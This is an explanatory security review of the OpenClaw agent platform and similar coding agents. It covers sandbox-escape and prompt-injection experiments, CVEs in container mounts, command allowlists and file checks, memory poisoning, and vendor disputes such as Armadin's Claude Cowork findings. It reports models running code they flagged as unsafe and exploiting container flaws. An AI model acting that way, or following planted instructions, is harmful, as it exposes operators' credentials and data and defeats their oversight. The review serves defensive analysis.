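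The paper's most alarming figure is that OpenClaw resisted only 17% of "sandbox escape" attacks. The sandbox in this test was an ordinary directory that the agent was supposed to stay in. Without the approval layer, the test software recorded commands that left the directory but didn't block them, and most models simply read the file they had been asked to read. The result supports the advice, which Shan and colleagues also give, to use a real container, but it doesn't measure how well a container works.

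No people acted as approvers. Under a strict policy, a request for approval that nobody answered presumably counted as a block, whereas a tired developer might have approved it. The scenarios also include requests an operator could reasonably make, such as identifying the operating system. An agent that refused everything would score 100%, and the study didn't test whether useful work still succeeded.

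### Penetration tests and what the host shares

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research attacked two commercial agents to see which safeguards worked. The first agent proposed fixes for bug reports on GitHub. The testers got past both its command filter and its human approval step. A maintainer had to tag a report before the agent worked on it, and the developers treated the tag as consent to everything the agent then did. But the testers could hide instructions in a report so that the agent received them and the maintainer saw nothing unusual.

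The agent's container also failed to limit the damage. The testers could contact an outside server from inside it and reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

The second product let customers build their own agents. Its containers had unrestricted outgoing network access and very little system-call filtering. Files also persisted between containers, so one customer might have been able to read another's files. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote access, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway.

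The tests show that running an agent in a container guarantees little isolation by itself. Both containers lacked the network restriction that OpenClaw's default sandbox has, and the first could reach storage that the task didn't require. Two products are too few to show how common such weaknesses are, and the testers had the first product's source code, which sped up their work.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports nine serious attacks that came through what the host shared with the container, and none that escaped the container's namespaces or privileges. Weak settings are also a risk. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited deliberately introduced container flaws.

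Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. They found a flaw in which leftover containers could exhaust the host's resources, and they warned that the many layers of policy make it easy to write a rule that doesn't do what the writer intended. OpenClaw had listed formal verification (a mathematical proof that software meets its specification) among its sandbox defences, but the repository containing that work had since disappeared, so an operator can't count it as evidence.

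### Untested controls and attackers who don't adapt

None of these experiments tested a direct-message policy. In the worm tests, the researchers delivered messages through OpenClaw's command line and a simulated channel, so pairing and sender lists presumably had no effect. A sender list should have blocked the worm when it came from an unlisted agent, but it wouldn't have helped once a permitted colleague's agent was infected.

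The evidence on tool policies is mostly indirect. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) finds that agents often choose a more powerful tool than the task needs, and that instructions not to do so help only a little when a tool has just failed. These findings are a good reason to remove unneeded tools, but they don't show how much harm removing them prevents. Most security benchmarks don't vary the controls. For example, in *SeClaw*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) run every task in the same kind of fresh container, which allows a fair comparison of models but can't show how much harm the container prevents. They haven't yet published results for any model.

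The attackers in the two OpenClaw experiments also didn't redesign their attacks around the controls. The worm followed fixed templates, and the approval layer faced a fixed list of scenarios with at most three turns each. Retrying alone raised the worm's success against DeepSeek from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after up to three. A determined attacker would also rewrite a command that a filter had refused, so the results for text filters are probably too favourable. Rewriting a command doesn't give a container access to a file that the operator left out, so the sandbox result should hold up better unless someone finds a flaw in the sandbox itself.

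Both experiments used software from early 2026. OpenClaw has since fixed many flaws and changed several defaults, and most of the models have successors, so the exact percentages are out of date. The unsandboxed condition in the worm test is still relevant, however, because OpenClaw apparently still leaves its sandbox off.

### The cost in finished work

The best measurements of lost work come from *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Code and Codex, on the same 89 command-line tasks under three levels of restriction. Each combination tried each task three times at each level. Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest level, for example because they required something the policy forbade, so the table gives success rates for the other 82.

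| Level | Restrictions | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | None; the agent runs as root | 72.5% |
| Non-root | The agent runs as an ordinary user | 66.9% |
| Strict | Ordinary user, read-only system files, and network access to approved domains only | 65.1% |

Most of the loss came from removing root access. The strict level's additional file, network and privilege restrictions added less than two points to the loss on average, which is encouraging for an operator who already runs her agent as an ordinary user.

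Results varied widely around the average. Across all 89 tasks, the strict level reduced success by 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 and 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, but Grok's cost per task rose by 167%. The smallest cost increase was 16%, for GPT-5.6 Luna, which lost 18 points of success. Small differences between models mean little with only three attempts per task, but all 12 combinations had lower success rates and higher costs.

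Agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. More often, they ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. In 200 runs that the researchers examined closely, nearly all the added cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source because the agent couldn't install it. The researchers hadn't told the agents about the restrictions, so an agent that knew about them in advance might waste less effort.

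OpenClaw's default sandbox could reduce task success more than these figures show. The strict level allowed 205 domains, while OpenClaw's container has no network access. The standard solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks need something from the network, and an offline agent would probably fail many of those tasks unless the operator had put the necessary files in the image.

Approval prompts also take time. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenClaw user who reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on them and then chose weaker settings. One complaint isn't a measurement, but the approval-layer study left out the time users spend on prompts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests should count wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria.

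Davidovich and colleagues, whose employer, Accomplish AI, paid for the study, measured only the work lost to the restrictions, not whether they stopped attacks. The worm experiment tested whether restrictions stopped attacks but didn't measure the work lost. Operators therefore can't compare the harm prevented with the work lost for any single configuration.

The developer can at least predict where the agent will do worse. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the strict policy, success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. To check which kind of task hers is, she can run her billing tests by hand in the container before giving the task to the agent.

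## Which flaws have broken these controls?

A control can also fail because of a mistake in its own code. The 470 OpenClaw advisories (notices that describe a security flaw) that Suwansathit and colleagues classified arrived at a rate of about six a day. They fall on every part of the software:

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
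| Incoming chat messages | 119 | 25.3% |
| Checks on shell commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Other handling of tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| The container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Everything else | 17 | 3.6% |

The container accounts for a fairly small share of the advisories, but its flaws are about as severe as the gateway's. Of its 39 advisories, 16 have a high or critical rating, compared with 54 of the gateway's 121. Many of the flaws come from a few mistaken assumptions, and several of these assumptions led to new flaws after OpenClaw had fixed the earlier ones.

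### Assuming that settings come from the operator

OpenClaw uses its configuration to build the command that launches a container. Until February 2026, it copied the settings for bind mounts, networking and security profiles into that command without checking them, on the assumption that the operator had written them.

According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-27002*, an attacker could exploit this flaw by influencing the sandbox configuration, or if the operator pasted in configuration from an untrusted source. Suwansathit and colleagues identify malicious plugins and agents that can write to their own configuration as other routes. The altered settings could put the container on the host's network, switch off its system-call filter or mount the Docker socket, which amounts to control of the host. Release 2026.2.15 fixes the flaw, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27002*, dated 18 February 2026.

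The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six. A new 208-line module rejects mounts of system directories and of the Docker socket. Suwansathit and colleagues infer from the imbalance between added and removed lines that the sandbox's isolation had come entirely from Docker's defaults, and that nothing in OpenClaw stopped a configuration from turning them off. The earlier lack of a mount check is good evidence for this, but the line count is weaker evidence because the additions presumably include tests.

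### Assuming that local connections are safe

ClawJacked, a flaw that the security company Oasis Security found in February 2026, let a website take over an agent when the operator visited the site. OpenClaw relaxed its checks for connections from the host itself, setting no limit on failed logins and approving new devices without asking anyone (The Hacker News, 2026). A script on a web page could exploit this because it runs on the operator's computer, inside the browser, and browsers don't stop such scripts from opening this type of connection to local programs.

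The attack required a running gateway with a password that the script could guess. A long random token would probably have stopped it. An attacker who got in had an administrator's access to the agent, its configuration and its logs. The DM policy didn't block the attacker's instructions because they didn't arrive through a chat app. The default of accepting connections only from the host didn't prevent the attack either. OpenClaw released a fix within a day, in version 2026.2.25 on 26 February. By May, it limited failed browser logins even on the host and counted them separately for each website.

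Chat platforms can sign the notifications they send to the gateway so that the gateway can recognise forgeries. Suwansathit and colleagues describe ten advisories in which OpenClaw accepted notifications without verifying the signature, often because it exempted local or proxied connections. OpenClaw now checks every signature and has removed the exemption for proxies. A proxy on the host causes a similar problem for logins, because it can make an outside visitor look local. OpenClaw no longer treats a connection as local if it carries a proxy's headers but comes from an address that the operator hasn't listed as a trusted proxy.

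OpenClaw also trusted local programs too much. In May 2026, the security company Cyera published four flaws under the name Claw Chain. One of them, CVE-2026-44118, affected an interface that programs on the host use to reach the gateway's tools. Each program reported whether it was acting for the owner, and OpenClaw didn't verify this. An attacker who controlled a process on the host with a valid access token, such as a process the agent had started, could change the gateway's configuration and schedule jobs. According to The Hacker News, OpenClaw has issued separate tokens to owners and non-owners since release 2026.4.22, and it now identifies the owner only by the token.

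Suwansathit and colleagues also reconstruct an attack from three older flaws. A tool call could specify which gateway to contact, so a manipulated model could send the gateway's login token to an attacker's server. The attacker could then use the token to rewrite the list of approved commands. The researchers call this chain a complete route to running code on the host. However, the attacker also has to reach the gateway, which by default doesn't accept connections from other machines. OpenClaw now restricts the addresses a tool call may use and blocks this way of changing the approval list.

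### Assuming that a checked file stays the same

Before a sandboxed agent writes to a file, OpenClaw checks that the path leads inside the sandbox. If another process redirects the path between the check and the write, the data ends up somewhere else. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Two of the Claw Chain flaws belong to this class. CVE-2026-44112 allowed writes outside the permitted directory, and CVE-2026-44113 allowed reads outside it. According to Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026), an attacker must first run code inside the OpenShell sandbox, which might be possible through prompt injection or a malicious plugin. The attacker could then read credentials on the host or plant a program there. Cyera reported the flaws on 22 April, and OpenClaw merged fixes the next day.

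These two flaws were in OpenClaw's code for passing files to and from an OpenShell sandbox. Cyera describes them as flaws in OpenShell, but OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) lists the affected package as OpenClaw. Operators who had chosen OpenShell for its stricter policies were therefore exposed, but those using OpenClaw's Docker sandbox weren't.

Docker users had also been exposed to two similar flaws in OpenClaw's sandbox file handling, which OpenClaw had fixed six weeks earlier in release 2026.3.11. GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026) describes one in which OpenClaw checked the destination of a write but not the place where it first created a temporary file. OSV's *GHSA-xvx8-77m6-gwg6* (2026) describes the other, in which the last step of a write still used the original, unverified path.

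Checking the path again just before use shortens the gap but doesn't close it. For reads, OpenClaw now opens the file first and then verifies that file, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44113* (2026). Redirecting the path after that has no effect, because OpenClaw no longer uses the path to find the file. For writes, it resolves the real destination, refuses symbolic links and uses functions that can write only inside the permitted directory.

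### Assuming that a command's text shows what will run

The remaining Claw Chain flaw, CVE-2026-44115, affected the allowlist for shell commands. A command can include a block of text for a program to read, and the shell may replace variables in that block with their values before the program receives it. OpenClaw's check didn't cover this substitution, so an allowlisted command that appeared to print harmless text could print an API key.

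To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed some influence over the agent's commands. It affected only operators who had turned on the allowlist, because OpenClaw runs every command by default. Release 2026.4.22 fixed it. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw's exec allowlist analysis rejects shell expansion in unquoted heredocs*, the allowlist check now also reads heredocs and refuses any that the shell would expand.

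Published accounts differ on what the flaw lets attackers do. Cyera describes only data exposure, while *CVE-2026-44115* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says that attackers could execute unapproved commands. OpenClaw's advisory is closer to INCIBE's account because it refers to shell expansion in general, which can include running a command and inserting its output.

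OpenClaw had already fixed three flaws of this class between 22 and 24 February. Its filter had interpreted line breaks, programs that contain many smaller programs, and abbreviated option names differently from the shell. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that a longer denylist wouldn't help and that the filter has to interpret a command as the shell will and refuse whatever it can't parse. OpenClaw has moved toward this approach, but in July The Hacker News reported two more incomplete filters, both affecting commands on the host, that could let someone run commands they weren't authorized to run. Release 2026.6.6 fixed both.

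### What Claw Chain adds up to

Cyera argues that the four flaws are most dangerous when combined. An attacker with a single foothold in the sandbox could read the host's secrets, make himself the owner and plant something that survives a restart. Each action would look like ordinary agent activity to security software.

This is a fair account of what was possible, but few installations can have met every condition. The file flaws required OpenShell, the leak of variables required the command allowlist, and the false claim of ownership required a process that already held a token. Cyera does not report any victims.

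Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) reports about 65,000 exposed servers on the search engine Shodan and 180,000 on its competitor ZoomEye. The gap between these counts is a reason for caution, and neither measures how many servers are vulnerable. Some of the exposed servers could have the fix, and a gateway hidden from the internet could still be vulnerable because the attack comes in through text or a plugin that the agent handles.

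Slow updates are a better reason to worry. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* reports that a significant share of installations ran older versions, and that since at least February attackers had been targeting known flaws in versions before 2026.1.30. It gives no figures for the outdated installations or the attacks.

### Why a denylist of paths is hard to complete

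The third flaw from July concerned bind mounts. OpenClaw refused to mount sensitive directories such as `~/.ssh`, but it accepted parent directories such as `/home`. Chinmohan Nayak, who found the flaw, explained that the code checked whether the requested directory was inside a forbidden one, but not whether it contained one. A container with `/home` mounted could read every user's SSH keys, and one with `/var` mounted could reach the Docker socket. Release 2026.6.6 also fixed this flaw.

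Suppose a denylist contains only `/home/dev/.ssh`. The table shows which mounts three increasingly careful checks would stop:

| Requested mount | Is it inside a forbidden directory? | Also: does it contain one? | Also: where does the path really lead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `/home/dev/.ssh` | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `/home/dev` | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| `/home/dev/work/notes`, a symbolic link to `.ssh` | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
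| `/home/dev/.newtool`, which holds a password | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Writing the denylist more carefully can't fix the flaw in the last row, because the list has to name every place where any program keeps a secret, and someone can install a new program at any time.

OpenClaw got the third check wrong at first. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25472* (2026) explains that up to release 2026.2.23, OpenClaw fully resolved a path only if the whole path already existed. If the last directory was missing, OpenClaw could miss a symbolic link earlier in the path. The mount then appeared to be in a permitted place but led somewhere else once the missing directory existed. An attacker needed influence over the mount settings to exploit this. GCVE's *GHSA-m8v2-6wwh-r4gc* (2026) lists 2026.2.24 as the first patched release. A correct check resolves the part of the path that exists, adds the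 missing part, and compares the result with the list.

The February code that Suwansathit and colleagues print already includes a check for parent directories that would have rejected `/var`, but Nayak says there was no such check. OpenClaw may have lost it in a later change, or the printed code may differ from what OpenClaw released.

An allowlist avoids most of these problems. By default, OpenClaw permits mounts only from inside the workspace, and the denylist becomes the main protection when an operator lifts that restriction. The freelance developer lifted it to mount her billing project. Her mount is narrow, so the flaw didn't expose her keys. But if she had mounted `/home/dev` to save typing and trusted OpenClaw to leave out `.ssh`, she would have exposed them without an attacker tampering with the settings.

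Nayak and the maintainers also describe differently how easily an attacker could use the July flaws. The maintainers wrote in their advisories that the impact depends on the configuration and on "whether lower-trust input can reach that path." Nayak says a WhatsApp message was enough to run code on the host. They can both be right, because the default pairing policy keeps a stranger's message from reaching the model. The sender would need the operator's approval unless the operator had opened the agent to everyone.

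The Hacker News passes on advice to sandbox all non-main sessions. On a default installation, this doesn't cover WhatsApp direct messages, because they join the main session. The article's other advice, to remove exec from agents that people can reach by chat, does cover them.

### Why published severity scores differ

CVSS, the usual scale for severity, runs from 0 to 10 and combines judgements about how hard an attack is, what access it needs and what it damages. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 use different formulas, and assessors can disagree about the facts.

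OSV's *CVE-2026-27002* (2026) rates the severity of the unchecked container settings at 7.7 under CVSS 4.0, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-20964* (2026) rates it at 9.8 under CVSS 3.1. The higher score assumes an attack that needs no help from the operator and no special conditions. But according to the advisory, the attacker must first get their settings into the configuration, so 7.7 is more believable.

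Positive Technologies scores the February mount flaw 7.0, while VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.24* scores it 6.9. That trivial difference separates "high" from "medium" severity, so a company that patches only high-severity flaws quickly would patch this one quickly only if it used the Positive Technologies score.

The widest disagreement is about the Claw Chain flaw in file writes. OpenClaw's advisory rated it 5.3, and so at first did the public CVE record. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) shows that the record changed to 9.6 on 13 May, two days before Cyera announced the flaw as critical:

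| CVSS 3.1 judgement | Until 13 May | Since 13 May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty of the attack | High | Low |
| Effects beyond the vulnerable component | No | Yes |
| Damage to the integrity of data | High | High |
| Damage to availability | None | High |
| Score | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The original score seems too low, because the flaw lets a write leave the sandbox. Correcting the score for that alone would give 6.3. The rest of the rise to 9.6 comes from the judgements about availability and difficulty. Rating the damage to availability as high would by itself raise 6.3 to 8.2. OpenClaw's advisory mentions only misdirected writes, though overwriting the wrong file could presumably stop a system from working. Rating the attack as easy would by itself raise 6.3 to 7.7. Redirecting a path at the right moment is hard to do once, but a program already running in the sandbox can keep trying. For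 an operator, whether she uses OpenShell matters more than which score is right. OpenCVE puts the estimated likelihood of exploitation below 1% and doesn't list the flaw among those that attackers are known to have used.

The Hacker News gives the July flaws severity scores of 8.8 for each of the two command filters and 8.4 for the mounts. It calls ClawJacked high-severity but gives no score.

### What OpenClaw refuses to call a vulnerability

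All these scores concern flaws that OpenClaw accepted. It also publishes a list of findings that it usually closes without action, and prompt injection that bypasses no other control is only one of them. The others include:

- attacks by one user on another when both share a gateway or can edit its configuration
- complaints that an operator can read other sessions on her own gateway
- complaints that a session key doesn't authenticate anybody
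- missing web-security headers on a gateway that only the host can reach
- the absence of a separate approval for each command on a paired device
- missing signature checks in Discord code that OpenClaw doesn't contain.

The last item helps explain why a project that received six advisories a day wanted such a list. There is also a good argument in principle for the list, which is that a flaw is a broken promise, and OpenClaw never promised to protect users of one gateway from each other. If the maintainers accepted every report of a model doing something foolish, they could never close any of them, because no code change makes a model immune to manipulation.

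The rule that a vulnerability must cross a security boundary has odd results. GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026) records a flaw in which a sandboxed session could reveal the location of the real workspace to a helper session. OpenClaw published an advisory about this leaked directory name because it crossed the sandbox boundary. If planted text in the developer's public repository gets her unsandboxed agent to send away her SSH keys, that is not a vulnerability under the rule, because a default installation has no boundary to cross.

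Critics focus on what happens to the user. Microsoft's security researchers, quoted in The Hacker News's ClawJacked report, advised treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and said it doesn't belong on an ordinary workstation. They recommended running it on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with credentials created only for the agent. OpenClaw's maintainers could accept most of that description and still deny that it identifies a bug.

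The maintainers' definition is more useful for deciding what to patch, but a fully updated agent can still lose its owner's keys.

The exclusion is also narrower than it sounds. Suwansathit and colleagues count four advisories about outside text reaching the model's input, including one in which OpenClaw added Slack channel descriptions to the system prompt. In another, a message from one agent session arrived in a second session looking like an instruction from the user. OpenClaw now labels such messages by origin. The label is only a hint to the model, but the rest of the software can check it reliably.

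### The dispute over Claude Cowork

In 2026, Anthropic similarly disputed the risk of a reported sandbox escape in Claude Cowork, its product for office work. Cowork runs Claude Code inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how the security company Armadin got past several layers of protection on Windows. A service on the host accepts requests to run programs in the virtual machine. Armadin got its own code accepted as a genuine Anthropic program and found that the service passed on two settings without checking them. One let a command run as root, and the other removed the network restrictions.

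Armadin reported this flaw to Anthropic on 20 March. Anthropic replied four days later that it didn't qualify as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. Armadin confirmed the attack on version 1.9255.2.0 of Claude Desktop for Windows and published its findings on 1 July.

Anthropic's argument is strong when applied to the virtual machine's main purpose, which is to keep the agent away from the user's computer. Armadin's attack starts on that computer and moves into the virtual machine. The "escape" in the headlines led from an inner sandbox to the rest of the virtual machine, not to Windows. An attacker who can already run programs as the user can read the user's documents without this attack.

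Armadin is concerned about what an intruder gains besides the user's documents. Endpoint security software has trouble monitoring activity inside a virtual machine, so an intruder could work there as root, with an open network connection, on the computer of a user who doesn't know the virtual machine exists. The service also relied on each client to stay within its own session. Armadin recommends uninstalling Claude Desktop where nobody needs Cowork.

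The Claw Chain ownership flaw also required a local process, and OpenClaw fixed it within a day. In OpenClaw, the agent itself could have started that process, which is what the controls should contain. In Cowork, the process was a program that had reached the user's computer by some other means, so Anthropic was reasonable to deny that Armadin had broken the agent's confinement. That doesn't justify leaving the two settings unchecked, because a service that accepts "run this as root" from its clients is a weak layer regardless of which program calls it.

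Three weeks later, on 23 July, Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, an attack in the more important direction, from the virtual machine to the host. Accomplish AI also paid for Davidovich and colleagues' study of lost work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*, code in Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac could use a flaw in the Linux kernel to become root. It could then read the Mac's SSH keys and cloud credentials through a writable share of the host's files. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 users had been exposed. A separate kernel makes a virtual machine stronger than a container, but it didn't help here because the share gave root access to those files.

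TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls Anthropic's response a partial mitigation. Anthropic made Cowork run in the cloud by default, but people who still run it locally have to tighten the settings themselves. In its account of code execution on claude.ai, Anthropic acknowledges that running remotely limits what Claude can do. Code there runs in a gVisor container on a server and can't touch the user's computer, but Claude has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files.

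## What can still go wrong when every control works as designed?

Suppose one of the freelance developer's clients, a small software company, adds an OpenClaw agent to its Slack workspace. The agent can run commands and has a password for the customer database so that the support team can ask it about orders. Everyone in the workspace may message it. A new employee, whose own account can't access customer records, asks which customers are behind on their payments, and the agent sends her a list. Every control worked as designed. The gateway admitted an approved sender, the tool policy allowed a tool the agent needs, and the container connected only to the database the operator had permitted.

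OpenClaw uses the term "delegated tool authority" for the risk that anyone who can instruct an agent can use the agent's access. The agent logs in to the database with its own password, so a new employee gets the same access through it as the company's owner, and all their requests are logged under the agent's name. The company's rules about who may see which records stop applying wherever the agent has access. Even if the employee means no harm, hostile text in a customer's email she pastes in can steer the agent's tools.

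Giving each employee a separate history doesn't help, because the list came from a tool call, not from anyone's conversation. Sandboxing a session also doesn't hide its transcript from an unsandboxed agent on the same gateway, according to OpenClaw. OpenClaw's roles for shared gateways may prevent accidents within a team, but OpenClaw describes them as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation".

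A practical test is whether the operator would hand every approved sender the agent's passwords and files. If she would, one gateway is enough. If she wouldn't, she has to separate people further, and each step costs more:

| Separation | What it keeps apart | What people still share | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Histories | Ordinary conversation | Tools, files and credentials | One setting |
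| Agents on one gateway | Tools, workspaces and mounts | The gateway, its plugins and its configuration | A second set of rules to maintain |
| Gateways under one operating-system account | Configuration and chat logins | Every file the account can open, if either agent runs commands on the host | Two gateways to update |
| Gateways under separate accounts | Files and processes | The kernel and the machine's resources | Separate logins and file permissions |
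| Machines | Everything on the host | Outside accounts and networks that both can reach | A second computer or rented server |

Colleagues who trust each other but do different jobs need at most separate agents. Customers and employees should have separate gateways under separate accounts, and people who might attack each other should have separate machines. A provider that hosts several organisations should run an isolated gateway for each. Separate gateways must also use different credentials, because two gateways with the same database password have the same access to the database.

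Under OpenClaw's guidance, one shared agent is acceptable if its users belong to the same team and it does only company work. The agent should run on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own operating-system user, browser profile and accounts. For the client, the cheapest sound arrangement is probably a shared agent whose database account can read only order statuses. The support team would then have to look up payments the old way.

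### The hostile repository with strangers blocked

The freelance developer has followed nearly all the available advice. Only her own number is on the allowlist. Each session runs in its own container, and elevated mode is off. A proxy limits the network to GitHub and the npm package registry, because the agent has to install packages and submit its work. The container holds a GitHub token and the billing project, which she once mounted for all her sessions and then forgot about.

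A user asks the agent to fix a bug in a public repository, and the model follows an instruction planted in the documentation that targets the user's SSH keys. The attack fails because the keys aren't in the container. But an attacker who expected a container would have planted a different instruction, one that didn't depend on those keys.

The agent can read everything in the container, including the billing project and any passwords in its `.env` file. An easy way to narrow this gap is to put only a managed worktree of the public repository in the container, so that an attacker who copies the files gets what anyone could already download. The developer then loses the convenience of one mount for all tasks, and the agent can't look at her other projects for examples.

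An attacker can still get a stolen file out of the container through an account on either of the two permitted sites. The best response is to install the packages in the image beforehand and give the agent no network access while it works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar default on a much larger scale, in which the company's computing clusters block all outbound traffic. This restriction is a bigger drawback for tasks that need more from the network. An internal package mirror that allows downloads but blocks uploads is a reasonable compromise, but somebody has to maintain it.

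Planted text can lead the agent to misuse the GitHub token even if nobody steals it. If it is the developer's ordinary token, the agent can alter her other repositories over a connection that the proxy is supposed to allow. A token that expires after an hour instead of a year gives a thief less time to use it, but a program can do a great deal in an hour, so limiting the token's permissions protects her more than shortening its life. With a token that can only push branches to one repository, the worst result is a bad branch in that repository. She should use both limits and keep the token outside the container, where a proxy can add it to requests. She will then need a separate token for each project, and an overnight job will occasionally fail because its token has expired.

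Data can also leave through the agent's message tool. The gateway sends the messages, so the container's network settings don't apply to them, and planted text could lead the agent to send part of the billing project to the wrong person. She can confine the tool to the current conversation, but then she can't ask the agent to tell Martin that his invoice is ready.

The agent's reply can still mislead the user. It might say that the bug is fixed and that she only needs to run one command on her own computer to finish. Neither the sandbox nor the tool policy checks whether a reply is true, so she has to treat a command in a reply as suspiciously as one from a stranger. In groups, replies can also reveal data by accident. OpenClaw's `/verbose` and `/trace` options can print tool arguments and other data the model received, and OpenClaw advises keeping them off in public rooms.

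### A reader agent without tools

All these measures limit what an attacker gains after the model has followed the planted text. OpenClaw also suggests keeping such text away from the agent that has the tools. A separate reader agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, summarises the web page or log, and the main agent receives the summary. A reader with no tools can't run a command or open a file, even if it follows hostile text.

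The reading agent can still be misled by hostile text into writing a harmful summary. It might report that the project requires a certain setup command, and the main agent would have little reason to doubt this. The arrangement is much safer if ordinary software restricts the reading agent's answer to a form. For a failed build, the form might contain a line number, one of the project's existing test names and one of ten error types. An attacker could still make those answers wrong but couldn't use them to pass new instructions to the main agent.

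The operator pays for a second model call on every document, waits longer for the result, and loses any detail that the form has no field for. OpenClaw gives no figures for how many attacks a reader stops or how much work it spoils, so the operator has to test it on her own tasks.

A reader agent doesn't suit the bug fix itself, because the agent making the fix has to read the exact code it is changing, and a comment in that code can contain an instruction as easily as the documentation can. A reader agent does work well for email. OpenClaw can start a run automatically when an email or another event arrives, so an outsider's text can reach the model even if the DM policy blocks every stranger. OpenClaw treats this input as untrusted even when it comes from a system the operator controls. For these runs, it recommends a strong model, the `messaging` profile or something stricter, and a sandbox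 where possible.

OpenClaw also advises turning off web search, page fetching and the browser for tool-enabled agents that don't need them. A coding agent without these features has to rely on the documentation it already has, which is a problem when a library has changed since the model was trained.

### When the host trusts the agent's files

A coding agent produces files that somebody will use outside the sandbox, and some of these files can contain settings that make other programs run commands. In the repository task, the container may work correctly throughout, but the developer then opens the finished project in her editor. The editor may read a list of tasks from the project, and git may read a setting that names a helper program. Both programs run under her account, so settings that the agent wrote inside the container can cause commands to run outside it.

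Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reported seven ways across the boundary in four coding products. The three work for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection against this problem. They tested Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. Four of the seven findings depended on project files that something outside the sandbox later trusted:

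| Weakness | Products | Vendors' replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program outside the sandbox ran or obeyed files that the agent had written | Cursor (three findings), Antigravity (one) | Cursor fixed all three; Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| The sandbox's rules allowed everything they didn't forbid | Antigravity | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| The approval rules trusted a command's name and ignored its arguments | Codex | OpenAI fixed it and paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
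| The agent could reach Docker, which runs outside the sandbox | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The three teams disagreed |

Cohen and colleagues' summary says only that the Docker issue is fixed. Pillar Security's *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All* describes how the vendors responded. Cursor rated the problem high severity and fixed it. OpenAI paid a bounty but classified the report as informational, because a user has to grant Codex network permission before it can reach Docker. Gemini CLI's team considered the behaviour documented and not a bug. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that three vendors have patched. That would be all of them, since the four products come from three companies, but the article also reports that Google left its two Antigravity findings unpatched.

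Google's reason was that both attacks are hard to carry out, since the user has to trust a repository that contains hostile text or be deceived in some other way. That is a fair point about attacks on a particular person, but a weaker one about the product, because developers often open unfamiliar repositories and an attacker can wait for one of them to do so. The freelance developer's repository task already meets Google's condition.

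Cohen and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they write that an agent that can write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place." The container in the repository task still kept the agent away from the developer's SSH keys while it worked. It also gave her a chance to look at the changes before anything ran on the host, which she would not have had without a sandbox.

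The developer's review is most useful if she reads the changes as plain text before she opens the folder in an editor or runs anything. She should start with the files that make other programs run something, such as editor tasks, git settings, build scripts and the test command in `package.json`. Cohen and colleagues recommend that products demand explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes such a file. This would take much less work than a full review, but it requires a list of those files, which can easily be incomplete. They also want the programs that act on these files to run under the same restrictions as the agent. The developer can come close to that by running the tests, and even her editor's helper programs, inside the container or a virtual machine, though setup takes longer and some editor features may not work.

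Review becomes less reliable as the agent writes more. A reviewer will probably notice a new download command among 20 changed lines but may miss it among 2,000. If the project has an automatic build service, pushing a branch may also run the agent's code there before anyone has read it, with access to whatever passwords are stored in the service. The project's maintainers can prevent that by requiring approval before each build or by removing the passwords from builds of unreviewed branches, but either choice slows down releases.

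Pillar Security's own product records which files an agent wrote and which unsandboxed programs later read them. This record doesn't prevent execution, but after an attack it could help the developer find out what ran. Cohen and colleagues publish no test of the product.

### Stored memory

An agent's notes can carry an attack, just as its code can. Suppose the model, while reading the hostile repository, writes in its memory file that the developer prefers to install packages from a certain address. A week later, she asks for help with the billing project, OpenClaw adds the note to the model's input, and the agent follows it. The note looks like something she once said, and it presumably lacks the warning labels that OpenClaw puts around web pages and other outside content, because it comes from the agent's own workspace.

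Typing `/reset` leaves the note in place, and the worm that Zhang and colleagues tested survived restarts in much the same way.

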